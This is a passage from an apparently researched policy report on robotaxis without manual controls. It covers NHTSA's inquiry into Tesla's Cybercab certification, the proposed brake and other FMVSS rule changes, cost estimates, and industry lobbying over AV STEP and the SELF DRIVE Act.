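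NHTSA has rejected this reading of the brake rule before. It refused to set aside the words "foot control" for Google, and later read the standards as requiring hand and foot controls in Zoox's driverless car. But it closed the Zoox inquiry without a final ruling on the certification. Tesla can therefore say that the agency has stated its view but has never held a manufacturer to it in a formal decision.

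### What NHTSA is examining

NHTSA opened its inquiry, audit query AQ26002, on the day of the launch. According to the opening file, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine "the process and technical data" behind the certification and how far Tesla relied on deciding that certain standards did not apply. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, although Tesla had put only "a small number" into service. According to the file, Tesla plans to add more cars and locations gradually.

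Regulators investigate only certifications that they believe might violate the rules, according to *Federal regulators are investigating Musk’s new steering-wheel-free Cybercabs a day after launch* (Condon, 2026). NHTSA said in its public statement that it was working on eight changes to the standards, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, but that the existing standards remain in force until it finishes.

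NHTSA writes in the file that the cars lack "permanently attached, conventional manual controls", not simply that they lack manual controls. Carscoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* reports that a week later, the agency asked Tesla whether a person can drive the car using temporarily attached controls, and whether Tesla relied on such controls when it certified the car. These questions suggest that NHTSA chose the words "permanently attached" to leave room for a wheel and pedals that staff could connect and then remove.

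If Tesla used temporary controls to certify the Cybercab, it may have a legal problem. Federal law prohibits companies from disabling safety equipment that the standards require. If Tesla attached a pedal to satisfy the brake standard and removed it before passengers got in, it arguably disabled required equipment. Tesla would have a stronger defense if it used the controls only to run tests, such as the stability test, which involves turning a steering wheel. GM planned to test its driverless Bolt in much the same way, although it also asked for an exemption. NHTSA has not said that Tesla used temporary controls.

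The word "conventional" may matter too, because the Cybercab seems to have an unconventional control. Soon after the launch, riders found a hidden touchscreen panel with a virtual joystick. TechSpot says it lets someone drive the car by dragging a finger across the screen. But Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* reports that neither of the two riders who posted videos of it could get the car to move. If the joystick works only for staff, it does not give passengers a manual override.

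If a working joystick counts as a manually operated driving control, the Cybercab might still need a pedal under NHTSA's proposed rule, which could complicate Tesla's position.

### Twenty-one questions and a confidential answer

NHTSA sent its questions on 10 September in a special order, which is a legal demand rather than a request. Tesla faced penalties of up to $139 million if it failed to answer fully and truthfully, Lambert reports, and a responsible officer had to swear to the answers. There were 21 requests, and several went to the heart of Tesla's argument:

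- **Standards that do not apply.** NHTSA asked which requirements Tesla had decided were inapplicable, with the full justification for each.
- **The foot brake.** It quoted the requirement for a foot control, reminded Tesla that no manufacturer can certify compliance without one, and asked how the Cybercab complies.
- **Contrary evidence.** It asked for any information indicating that the cars do not comply, even from tests or analyses that Tesla considered invalid.

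The last request may be the most useful because it requires Tesla to disclose any warning from its engineers or lawyers that the car needed a pedal, even if the company rejected the advice.

The answers were due on 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla has since replied, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, reports that the public version is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA has not announced a finding.

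In July 2025 NHTSA asked about Tesla's first robotaxi service, which used ordinary Teslas. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports that Tesla requested confidentiality for that response too, and that no public version was available. Zoox also withheld a great deal in 2022, but it published how many standards it had tested its car against and where it had adapted the official procedures. Tesla may have good commercial reasons to keep its engineering secret, but those reasons apply less clearly to its reading of a published regulation.

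### Why Tesla left out the controls

Tesla's executives have talked about the missing controls mostly to investors, and they have given several reasons.

When Musk unveiled the Cybercab in October 2024, he said it should cost less than $30,000, according to Forrester's *Tesla Seeks To Join The Robotaxi Party With Cybercab*. Leaving out the wheel and pedals presumably lowers the cost, although Musk did not give that as the reason. On an earnings call a year later, quoted by InsideEVs, he said that people might want a car with a steering wheel and pedals to accelerate in a particular way. Tesla designed the Cybercab for taxi work, so it did not have to cater to them. In April 2026, Musk also argued that 90 percent of miles are driven with one or two people in the car, which explains the Cybercab's two seats but not its lack of pedals.

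Weeks after the Cybercab's unveiling, someone on an earnings call asked when Tesla would offer a cheaper car that was not meant to be a robotaxi. Musk called a regular $25,000 model "pointless" and said it would be "completely at odds with what we believe", according to *Tesla's Cybercab backup plan* (2025), a Bloomberg report in The Star. This is the clearest reason he has given, and it rests on his belief that cars would drive themselves rather than on safety or cost. He did not want to build a car on any other assumption.

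**Safety.** In May 2025, Musk told Sean Duffy, the transportation secretary, that autonomous driving would "reduce accidents by a factor of 10". That is a reason to automate driving whether or not the car has a brake pedal. In July 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, reported more than 380,000 miles of robotaxi driving without human supervision and "zero notable incidents", according to the transcript in Tesla (2026). Tesla covered those miles before the Cybercab entered service, in cars with a steering wheel and pedals. Elluswamy said the same software would run in both kinds of car. The record may therefore support the software, but it also suggests that the software does not require removing the controls.

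None of these executives argued that a pedal would be dangerous in a Cybercab, as Google and GM did about their own cars. Tesla could easily have made that argument. When Tesla began testing a version without a steering wheel, InsideEVs pointed out that a passenger in a two-seat robotaxi with a wheel can reach it. A robotaxi with a back seat can keep its passengers away from the controls. If Tesla has made that argument to NHTSA, it is in the confidential file.

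In October 2025, the chair of Tesla's board, Robyn Denholm, told Bloomberg that the Cybercab "can have a steering wheel and pedals" if Tesla has to include them. She added that Tesla had originally planned the Model Y without them too, and that the company would work with regulators if it could not sell something "because it needs something". Tesla would probably not offer so readily to put the controls back if it thought they were dangerous.

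However, the remark is weaker evidence than it looks. Denholm seems to have been describing a car that people could drive themselves, where a wheel is obviously useful. Supercar Blondie's *Tesla has major obstacle in its way* also reports that Musk contradicted her on 6 November and confirmed that the Cybercab would have no manual controls.

Her remark also shows that some commercial pressure favoured keeping the controls. Some investors saw a steering wheel as the safer business choice because they worried that Tesla's software would not be ready, and that the company would struggle to grow without a cheap car that people could drive. By omitting the wheel, Musk bet on full autonomy. The bet could pay off enormously if Tesla can build Cybercabs by the million, but it could leave the company with cars that nobody can use if the software falls short. Tesla stands to gain far more from a huge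 robotaxi fleet than from saving on parts, which the charge that companies remove controls to save money overlooks.

Tesla also has a strong business incentive to avoid crashes. Musk told investors in July that if Tesla injured even one person, the injury would be "worldwide headline news" and regulators would immediately clamp down. But that incentive doesn't show whether giving passengers a pedal would prevent more crashes than it caused.

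### The best case for Tesla

Tesla can fairly argue that it is only slightly ahead of the rules. NHTSA has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars without manual controls, and it has already found one such car, the Zoox, at least as safe overall as a compliant one. The Next Web suggests that Tesla may be anticipating a rule change rather than defying a settled rule, which is a less serious accusation. An exemption application also might not have tested how well the Cybercab drives, because NHTSA says it has no authority to require better driving from the software when it decides whether to grant an exemption.

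Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, told investors that the company had been "open and honest" with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years. Axios reports that he described the agency as a partner but did not go so far as to say they were "in lockstep".

These are good reasons for leniency, but they are weak evidence that the certificate is correct. If the foot brake requirement already did not apply to driverless cars, NHTSA would have less need to change it, although agencies sometimes amend a rule to remove doubt. The Zoox finding concerned a different car and came with operating conditions that NHTSA can tighten, while Tesla's certification has no such conditions. NHTSA can still investigate defects and order recalls, but it cannot decide in advance where the Cybercab operates or how quickly the fleet grows.

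### What the inquiry can settle

NHTSA can use AQ26002 to find out which standards Tesla treated as inapplicable, whether it used temporary controls, and whether it took reasonable care. A manufacturer that took reasonable care may not have broken the law on false certificates, even if its car fails a standard. Tesla might say that it made an honest mistake about an unclear rule, but that would be hard to argue for the brake, given what NHTSA had already told Google and Zoox.

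The inquiry is not designed to find out how well the Cybercab drives or whether its passengers would be safer with a pedal, so a finding for or against Tesla would not settle either question. Electrek reported in April that Tesla was building the Cybercab both with and without a steering wheel, which would put it in a better position than most companies to compare the safety of the two designs. If it has made that comparison, it has not published the results.

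NHTSA may also never rule on Tesla's argument. It could close the inquiry by granting an exemption, as it did with Zoox, or finish rewriting the brake standard first. A new standard would let Tesla certify future Cybercabs without a pedal, but it would not by itself correct the certificates on cars already built, because a manufacturer certifies each car to the standards in force when it was made.

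## Rewriting the vehicle safety standards: the reasoning and the cost estimates

NHTSA proposes to change the rule that a car must have a foot brake, which has been an obstacle for both Zoox and Tesla. The agency is also working through the other standards that assume a human driver. It expects that once it has finished, "individual vehicle exemptions may no longer be necessary". A company could then certify a car without a steering wheel or pedals the same way as an ordinary sedan.

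When NHTSA amends a standard, it must explain why and consider what the change will cost or save. Its notices give the regulator's reasons, which may differ from the companies', but they are a natural place to look for estimates of how much money removing a control saves and for evidence that keeping it is dangerous.

### From Google's letter to the 2026 proposals

In 2016 NHTSA refused to interpret its standards as allowing Google to omit the foot brake, so only a change to their wording could permanently remove the requirement. In February 2018 the agency asked the public which rules hindered cars without manual controls. Its May 2019 advance notice focused on how to test such cars. NHTSA also spent several years studying how 81 of its standards could apply to new vehicle designs.

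In a request for comment, NHTSA said it had assumed that a human would be driving and had sometimes drafted standards in a way that "inadvertently creates unintended and unnecessary barriers" to technology it could not foresee. That is a fair description of a stability test that measures the angle of a steering wheel. The foot brake requirement was more deliberate, since NHTSA expected a person to use the brake to avoid obstacles.

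NHTSA dealt with crash protection first. In a final rule of March 2022, it excluded vehicles that carry no people from its occupant-protection standards and defined "manually operated driving controls", the term on which the later proposals depend. AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* describes the proposal behind that rule, in which NHTSA planned to apply the frontal protection requirements for passengers to the traditional driver's seat if the car had no steering wheel. This protection was fairly easy to carry over because a person in that seat can get hurt in a crash no matter who is driving. A brake pedal, however, protects people by letting them intervene, and nobody is supposed to intervene in a car that only a computer drives.

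The crash-avoidance standards took longer. According to the National Law Review, NHTSA kept one large rulemaking open for them from 2018 until it split the work into smaller ones. These may go faster because the agency can start with the standards that are easiest to revise.

In March 2026 NHTSA proposed changes to FMVSS 102, which covers the gear display, and to FMVSS 103 and 104, which cover defrosting and wiping the windshield. It has also proposed updating FMVSS 110, which covers tire placards (the labels that list a car's tire pressures). In June it proposed changes to the brake standard, FMVSS 135.

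A draft revision of FMVSS 108, the lighting standard, followed in October. EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps* (2026) reports that some requirements for turn signal, hazard warning and headlight controls would apply only to cars with manual driving controls. Manufacturers could also fit cyan lamps to show other road users that the computer is driving. NHTSA still plans to update the standards for controls and displays, mirrors, stability control, sun visors and warning labels.

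Some press accounts treat the removal of the brake pedal requirement as already decided. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* refers to an "earlier decision" to drop it, but the June document was only a proposal. *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that manufacturers must follow the existing standard until a final rule takes effect. NHTSA seems not to have issued a final rule on the pedal by early December. It did publish 14 final rules on 3 June, including one on the standard that limits how far a crash may push the steering column backwards. But according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), these rules removed obsolete text after NHTSA had brought in replacement standards.

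### What would happen to the brakes

Under the June proposal, a car without manual driving controls would not need a foot pedal for its service brakes or a hand or foot control for its parking brake. An onboard system would have to activate both sets of brakes. A car that keeps manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements, even if a computer can also drive it.

The requirement for an on-board system is a real safeguard, because a car that depended on a control room for its brakes might be unable to stop if it lost its connection. NHTSA would prohibit a design in which "the braking signal can only be sent from outside the vehicle", according to the notice as quoted in the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026). Remote staff could still send braking commands, as long as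 the car's own ADS could brake too.

The limits on stopping distance stay the same, but NHTSA has to change how it measures it. *How NHTSA's FMVSS 135 proposal redefines brake validation* (Shete, 2026) discusses the existing definition, under which the measurement starts when somebody applies force to the brake control and ends when the car has stopped. A car without a brake control has no such starting point. NHTSA promises "alternative testing procedures" and says the updated standard will ensure that cars "can physically stop when commanded", so the measurement would presumably start with the computer's command to brake.

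The parking brake must still hold the car for five minutes on a 20 percent grade, which rises one metre for every five metres of horizontal distance, but NHTSA would no longer require the brake to work by friction. Sidley points out that makers of conventional cars could also benefit from that change.

The proposal also covers "telltales", or warning lights. The brake warning light alerts a driver to a fault, such as a loss of brake fluid, so she can stop and get the car repaired. In a car without a driver, the warning is useful only if it reaches the computer or somebody who can take the car out of service. In its official summary, NHTSA says only that the proposal would clarify the telltale requirements.

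All these requirements test whether the brakes can stop the car, but not whether the ADS applies them when needed. NHTSA acknowledges the gap and says it is separately developing requirements for how automated vehicles perform in real-world driving.

### Savings without figures

Cost is one of NHTSA's stated reasons for these changes. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (2026), NHTSA calls lower compliance costs the "primary benefit" of no longer requiring a gear display. But it has not estimated the saving, either per vehicle or in total. It says it cannot tell how many vehicles the change would affect because the market is still developing. A per-vehicle estimate based on conventional cars might also be wrong, because their design is very different.

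NHTSA gives the same explanation for wipers and defrosters, adding that companies could save on components and labor.

| Standard | Requirement that would no longer apply without manual controls | Reason given | Saving | Treatment of safety | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMVSS 102 | Gear position display | The display helps a human driver avoid shifting errors | Not quantified | No loss expected | NHTSA |
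| FMVSS 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting, wiping and washing | The systems give a human driver a clear view | Not quantified | No "substantive adverse safety effects" expected | NHTSA |
| FMVSS 108 | Certain turn signal, hazard and headlight controls | The standard's assumptions about manual controls create barriers | No added cost expected from the optional cyan lamps | Benefit of the lamps not quantified | EconoTimes |
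| FMVSS 135 | Foot brake, and hand or foot control for the parking brake | Unnecessary regulatory burdens and costs | No figure in the official summary | "Without detriment to vehicle safety" | NHTSA |

The savings would be hard to calculate even with good figures for the price of parts. In the gear display notice, NHTSA assumes that if it kept the requirement, companies would seek exemptions rather than install the display. The change would therefore mainly save them the application and the wait, rather than the price of the display.

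The same is probably even more true of the brake pedal, because an exemption also limits how many cars a company can deploy. NHTSA's assumption is therefore more consistent with companies removing controls to reach the market sooner than with companies removing them to save money on parts.

NHTSA also proposed to make the gear display change effective immediately. The law normally requires at least 180 days between a new standard and its effective date, but the agency argues that companies do not need time to prepare for a rule that only lifts a requirement.

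### Useless, costly or dangerous

The notices and the commentary on them contain three easily confused claims: that a control serves no purpose without a driver, that removing it saves money, and that leaving it in is dangerous. The second is very likely true, although NHTSA has not estimated the savings for the gear display or the wipers. The other two claims need closer examination.

The argument that some parts serve no purpose without a driver is strong for the gear display. NHTSA requires the display because a driver who mistakes reverse for drive may cause a crash. An automated driving system selects the gear itself and doesn't need to read a display. The law also requires every standard to meet a safety need, so NHTSA has a good reason to drop a requirement once the need for it is gone.

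The argument is a little weaker for wipers. NHTSA accepts that manufacturers may want to keep them so that passengers can see out. It also expects companies to give passengers a safe way to get out of the car, by letting them see outside or by warning them of hazards, but it would leave manufacturers to decide how.

The brake pedal is much harder to dismiss as useless, because a passenger can stop a car without driving it. The proposals all start with a car that has no manual controls and cover which other requirements could then be dropped. That works well for a gear display, which nobody needs once the wheel and pedals are gone, but the brake pedal is itself a manual control. If the only reason for removing it is that nobody on board will drive, the argument doesn't account for a passenger who sees a danger the computer has missed.

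Reviewing the standards one at a time also makes it easy to overlook how the parts of a car work together. A passenger can't warn a driverless car about a flooded street if rain on the windshield keeps her from seeing the water. The wipers might matter more to a passenger with a brake pedal or stop button than to one who can do nothing.

In its notices on the gear display and windshield, NHTSA does not claim that passengers might misuse the equipment if it is left in, and it cites no evidence of such a danger. This is unsurprising, since a passenger cannot cause a crash by looking at a gear display.

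The claim that passengers could cause crashes by using manual controls is part of the debate about brakes. Crowell & Moring calls human controls "potentially" unsafe in some cases, and Shete, a vehicle safety and compliance specialist, describes the danger more strongly. NHTSA does not mention it in the official summary of the brake proposal or in the press release. If the agency had records of such crashes, it would have good reason to present them first.

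The proposal also suggests that NHTSA is not very worried about a passenger pressing a pedal. Companies could still install pedals, and an automated car with a steering wheel would have to have one, possibly within a passenger's reach. If NHTSA considered this a serious danger, it would probably have proposed a lock or a cover for use while the computer is driving. The danger may still be real, and experiments can test it, but the agency has not publicly given it as the reason for the change.

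NHTSA officials have sometimes claimed greater safety benefits than the agency did in its notices. When the agency announced its plans for the gear display, windshield and lighting standards, NHTSA reported its chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, as saying that removing the requirements would "reduce costs and enhance safety". In the notices on the gear display and the windshield, NHTSA predicted only that safety would not suffer.

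### When one pedal brings back the other rules

Giving passengers a brake pedal for emergencies might be expensive for a company, because NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with manually operated driving controls must meet all existing requirements, whether or not it has an automated driving system.

It is unclear whether a brake pedal on its own would count. The definition refers to controls for steering "and/or speed (accelerator and brake)", but a passenger could use the pedal only to slow the car. If the pedal did count, the company would have to add wipers, a gear display and whatever else the standards require for a human driver. It could avoid this by leaving out the pedal. A button that ends the trip would probably not cause the same problem.

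The rewritten standards could therefore give companies a new commercial reason to remove the brake pedal, even if they think passengers would be safer with one. NHTSA could fix this quite easily by stating that a brake intended only for emergencies does not make a car manually controlled.

### Objections from the states

AAMVA represents the officials who license drivers, register vehicles and enforce vehicle safety rules in the United States and Canada. It supports modernizing the brake standard but urged NHTSA not to remove manual brake controls. Its main concern is emergencies, particularly when a car has stopped working. Police officers and firefighters have traditionally used a car's manual controls to move or secure it, and AAMVA wants them to be able to do the same with a driverless car.

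The association also wants NHTSA to settle how the on-board braking system and any stop control for passengers will work together before it drops the pedal requirement. NHTSA has not yet taken a position on how a passenger should be able to stop the car. AAMVA fears that without common rules, cars will respond in different ways. It agrees with the agency that remote commands should not be the only way to apply the brakes, and wants anyone who operates a car remotely to hold proper driving credentials.

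AAMVA's objections are practical, and its members deal with automated vehicles on the road. The objections also account for first responders, whom a focus on the driver can easily miss, because a firefighter may need to control a car that she never intended to drive. But AAMVA gives no figures on how often responders have needed a brake pedal, and NHTSA's summary gives none on the harm a pedal might do. A control that responders can reach from outside the car might also serve them better than a pedal.

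Other comments to NHTSA favour removal. The agency received nearly forty comments about outdated standards, and Covington reports that the provisions they identified include manual control requirements that may impede automated vehicles. NHTSA (2026) gave the public another 30 days to comment on the brake proposal after a request from the law firm Varnum. An agency usually replies to comments when it issues a final rule, so AAMVA may have to wait until then to learn whether its comment persuaded NHTSA.

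States may be unable to act on these concerns by themselves. Where a federal standard covers some aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. If the federal brake standard allowed cars without pedals, a state law requiring pedals would probably conflict with it. An injured passenger could still sue the manufacturer, because federal law generally preserves ordinary liability claims even when a car complies with the standards.

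### Controls now, driving standards later

NHTSA has been working on the gap in its standards since at least December 2020, when it asked the public how it should define, assess and manage the safety of automated driving. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (July 2026) reported that the agency had announced the start of work on performance requirements for automated driving systems.

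That work is still at the research stage, and includes a three-year, $5 million project called A2SCEND. NHTSA also plans a rulemaking on ADS performance. The agency would begin by seeking comments on how to assess that performance. It hopes to eventually identify the driving skills an ADS needs and develop objective, repeatable tests for them.

NHTSA needs more time to set a standard for the computer's driving than to remove the pedal requirement, because its standards must be objective. Anyone with a test track can measure a stopping distance, but it is much harder to write a repeatable test of whether a computer will respond correctly to a police officer's hand signals or detect a child between two parked cars. The agency can remove the requirement for a foot control by changing a few sentences, but doing this first means that companies may be able to leave out the pedal years before NHTSA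 has decided how well the computer has to drive.

NHTSA argues that its power over defects covers the interval, because it can investigate an ADS that behaves dangerously and oversee a recall even if the car meets every standard. In the windshield notice, for example, it warns that a manufacturer's failure to keep an ADS's sensors clear could count as a safety defect. The Zoox recall over heavy smoke also shows that a recall can address a fault in how the software perceives its surroundings.

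NHTSA has a reporting system to support this power. Before 2021, it learned about crashes involving automation haphazardly, from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. Under a standing order, companies now have to report certain crashes within a set time, which lets the agency look for patterns. NHTSA relaxed some of the requirements in 2025 but says that most crashes companies had to report before must still be reported.

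If the brake rule were delayed, more of the cars running untested software would have a pedal while NHTSA worked out the test. The delay would not keep that software off the roads, since companies can already use it in cars with pedals.

The defect power is also a poor substitute for a driving standard because NHTSA generally uses it after signs of trouble. The agency's argument for supervising exempted cars supports doing more than that. In the July notice, it explained that an ADS may change so quickly that NHTSA needs to update the operating conditions as the technology develops or safety problems emerge. But it can attach those conditions only to an exemption. If it finishes rewriting the equipment standards before it has a driving standard, it will have less control over where new robotaxis operate than it now has over where Zoox's operate.

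### What a cost-benefit analysis can and cannot show

A simple calculation shows how little the missing savings estimates may matter. Let *S* be the money a company saves by leaving out the pedal. Let *C* be the average number of deaths that a pedal would cause over the life of one car, *P* the number it would prevent, and *L* the value that the analysis places on preventing a death. Ignoring injuries and other effects, the net benefit of removing the pedal is:

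*S* + (*C* − *P*) × *L*

If removal makes no difference to safety, *C* and *P* are equal and the second part of the sum is zero. Removing the pedal is then worthwhile whether it saves $5 or $500. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on NHTSA's statement that the change will not harm safety.

A very small effect on safety, in either direction, can matter as much as the entire saving from leaving out the pedal. Suppose, for illustration, that leaving it out saves $100 per car and that the analysis values preventing a death at $10 million. If pedals prevent one more death than they cause for every 100,000 cars, the loss of life from removing them cancels out the saving, and if they cause one more than they prevent, the benefit of removing them doubles to $200 per car.

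An effect of that size would be extremely difficult to detect in the early fleets. At one death per 100,000 cars, a fleet of 1,000 Cybercabs would be expected to have 0.01 deaths over its entire life, so a clean record would not show whether a pedal would have made those cars safer. Less serious crashes happen more often and could provide evidence sooner, especially if companies recorded what passengers tried to do before each crash.

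With good data, a cost-benefit analysis could show whether society gains from removing the pedal, but not why a company removed it. A company that cared only about money might still make the roads safer, and one that sincerely worried about passengers pressing the pedal might be wrong about the danger. The analysis would at least show how large the financial incentive is. NHTSA has asked for information to help it quantify the effects of the gear display and windshield proposals, and the companies that build these cars are in the best position to provide it.

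## Company accounts of cost and convenience, and what riders say

In July 2024, General Motors told shareholders that it was ending the Cruise Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi without a steering wheel for which it had sought an exemption, and moving its subsidiary Cruise to the next-generation Chevrolet Bolt. In GM's *Q2 2024 Letter to Shareholders* (2024), chief executive Mary Barra said the switch dealt with regulatory uncertainty over the Origin's "unique design" and that "per-unit costs will be much lower".

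GM expected the Bolt to be much cheaper than the Origin, even though the Bolt would presumably have kept its steering wheel, since GM chose it partly to avoid regulatory trouble. This doesn't fit well with the theory that companies leave out controls to save on parts. The Bolt may have been cheaper because GM could spread its design and tooling costs over cars sold to ordinary drivers, while the Origin was only useful as a robotaxi.

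But Barra gave no dollar figures, and the two vehicles differed in far more than their controls. She was also explaining GM's retreat from the Origin to investors, who would want to hear about savings. GM took a $600 million charge for stopping production of the Origin indefinitely, according to MarkLines, an automotive data service.

### Waymo keeps the wheel

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the biggest operator of paid robotaxi rides in the United States. When it announced a new electric vehicle built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr, Waymo (2021) promised that riders would "one day experience an interior without steering wheel and pedals". It emphasised headroom, legroom, reclining seats and screens, and a flat floor and low step that would make the car easier to enter.

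That vehicle, the Ojai, now carries passengers and has a steering wheel. EVwire reports that early concepts had no wheel and that Waymo added one to meet current regulations. The Next Web's *Waymo’s new Ojai robotaxi is cheaper to build, harder to break* describes the wheel as removable, and InsideEVs suggested that this could make the vehicle easier to approve than the Origin. If EVwire is right, Waymo added the wheel for legal reasons rather than because it thought passengers or police officers might need it.

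The Ojai still has most of the comforts Waymo promised in 2021, including the flat floor, low step and large screens. Waymo also cut costs without removing the wheel, by using fewer sensors. The wheel does waste a seat, because nobody is supposed to sit behind it.

Because Waymo keeps manual controls in its cars, it can expand without an exemption. By June 2026 it had thousands of robotaxis in 11 cities, according to Transport Topics' *DOT Moves to Scrap Brake Pedal Rule for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The exemption rules would have limited it to 2,500 cars a year without controls. If NHTSA drops the pedal requirement and Waymo removes its steering wheels as soon as the law allows, without publishing any new safety analysis, it probably kept them only to comply with the law.

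Zoox has done more than Waymo to build the cabin around its passengers, who sit facing each other. It told NHTSA that the design was meant partly to optimise their comfort. Comfort is a good reason to leave out a steering wheel, which takes up space and needs a seat that faces the road, but a weaker reason to leave out every manual override, because a brake control could fit on an armrest.

### What the parts are worth

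Companies have published very little about what a steering wheel and pedals cost them, so any calculation needs assumptions. Musk's target price for the Cybercab was under $30,000. This illustration assumes that leaving out the controls saves $1,000 per car and that a taxi driver costs $15 an hour for 2,000 hours a year. Neither assumption is based on a company's estimate.

- **Against the price of the car.** $1,000 is about 3.3 percent of $30,000.
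- **Against a driver's wages.** The driver costs $30,000 a year, as much as the whole car. The saving on controls pays for less than two weeks of driving.
- **Against a delay.** Zoox waited about eleven months for its commercial exemption. If a company could have used a car with a wheel to replace one driver during those months, waiting cost it $27,500 in wages.
- **Against GM's loss.** GM would have had to build 600,000 cars to recover its $600 million charge from savings of $1,000 each. At 2,500 cars a year, that would take 240 years.

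The conclusion survives quite large errors in the assumptions. If the controls cost $5,000, the saving would still equal only two months of the driver's wages. A robotaxi that works more than one shift a day replaces more than one driver, which makes the parts matter even less. (Remote staff, cleaning and maintenance would reduce the saving on wages, but a robotaxi needs those with or without a wheel.)

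The saving on wages does not depend on removing the controls, since Waymo makes it in a car with a steering wheel.

The cost of parts could still matter to a company that expects to build millions of cars. A saving of $1,000 per car would come to $1 billion on Tesla's first million Cybercabs. But Tesla would first have to get that many cars onto the road, and the missing controls made the Cybercab's certification doubtful.

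### Space, manufacturing, delay and investors

Cabin space is probably a stronger motive than saving on parts, although its value depends on how many seats the car has. If nobody may sit behind the wheel, a five-seat robotaxi can still carry four people, which is enough for most trips, but a two-seat Cybercab could carry only one. If Musk is right that 90 percent of miles involve one or two people, that is a reason to leave the wheel out of a two-seater, but the lost seat would matter little in a larger car.

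A company might also save on manufacturing by designing a simpler vehicle from scratch. GM meant the Origin to be such a vehicle but expected the Bolt to be much cheaper, which suggests that the savings require a large production run.

Regulatory delay has mostly been a reason to keep the controls. It helped end the Origin, and Waymo avoided it by fitting a steering wheel. Zoox and Tesla accepted the legal risk anyway, so they must have expected a benefit much larger than the saving on parts.

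One such benefit may be the design's effect on investors, who might take a bet on full autonomy, like Tesla's, as a sign of confidence in the software. Musk called a cheap conventional Tesla "pointless," which fits this explanation but also fits a sincere belief that people will soon stop driving, and public statements are not enough to distinguish between the two.

### The reporting program that NHTSA abandoned

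Companies have been more specific when lobbying the government, particularly over the ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP), a voluntary program that NHTSA proposed on 15 January 2025. Companies that joined would have reported data on their vehicles, some of it publicly, and could have received exemptions from the safety standards in return.

Automotive Dive reports that 18 organisations, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, supported the idea before NHTSA had published a proposal. In December 2024, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the carmakers' main lobby group, welcomed the plan because it would remove the cap on purpose-built vehicles.

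Three months later, after considering the details, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025) was much less enthusiastic. It told NHTSA that the burdens of reporting would probably outweigh the benefits of joining for most potential applicants. It objected to quarterly reports and to describing every minimal risk condition during development. It also wanted manufacturers to certify their own safety cases (the structured arguments that their vehicles are safe) instead of submitting them to an independent assessor.

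Some of these complaints were reasonable. The group pointed out that a count of hard stops means little unless NHTSA knows whether the car was avoiding somebody, and that the agency might collect more data than it could use. It also asked NHTSA to compare crash figures for driverless cars with those for conventional ones.

NHTSA had proposed restrictions on carrying the public and charging fares while staff rode in the car as a fallback. The group warned that companies might then push to remove the staff "even if they see benefits to maintaining such personnel". This is an unusually direct acknowledgement from the industry that a company might remove a human safeguard it considers useful because it needs the revenue. The group blamed the proposed rule for creating that pressure, and it had a point, because a company that kept its staff would earn less than one that removed them.

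The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, asked NHTSA to make the program mandatory, arguing that unproven technology should not operate on unpredictable public roads. The Transportation Trades Department, which represents unions, also called for mandatory standards and rigorous oversight.

NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring report that the agency expected "minimal" participation, based on the industry's response, and cited disagreements over independent assessment and the role of the states. The agency also argued that it was already removing regulatory barriers in other ways, such as faster exemptions. (Crowell & Moring date the original proposal to January 2026, but it was January 2025 according to NHTSA's notice.)

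Low participation is a fair reason to drop a voluntary program, but it could also have been a reason to cut the reporting requirements or make the program compulsory. On the same day, NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement. Companies therefore came closer to the design freedom they wanted without the reporting they had resisted. NHTSA can still demand data from Zoox under the company's exemption, and from other companies after certain crashes.

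### Bills to lift the cap

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in Congress on 5 February, would let manufacturers leave out controls such as steering wheels. It would also set safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that an industry group representing Waymo and others pushed for the bill, while unions opposed it. Representative Gus Bilirakis defended it, arguing that automation reduces human error.

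The increase in the exemption cap is in a separate bill, Representative Brett Guthrie's Motor Vehicle Modernization Act. According to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*, a draft would have raised the cap from 2,500 vehicles a year to 90,000. Even 90,000 would be far fewer than the millions of Cybercabs Musk wants.

Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected that a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities". A House subcommittee nonetheless advanced the bill 12 to 11 on 10 February. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reports that Debbie Dingell, its Democratic co-sponsor, withdrew her support and voted no, though she still expected a bipartisan law eventually.

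Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) records no action after that vote. Supporters hoped to attach the wider legislation to a highway funding bill. In May, a House committee advanced a version of the highway bill with rules for automated commercial vehicles, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether Congress would act on automated vehicles more broadly. Ogozalek (2026) then reported in *Graves* that the highway bill would not reach the House floor until after the August recess. Neither the SELF DRIVE Act nor Guthrie's bill appears to have become law by early December.

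### What the public thinks of driverless rides

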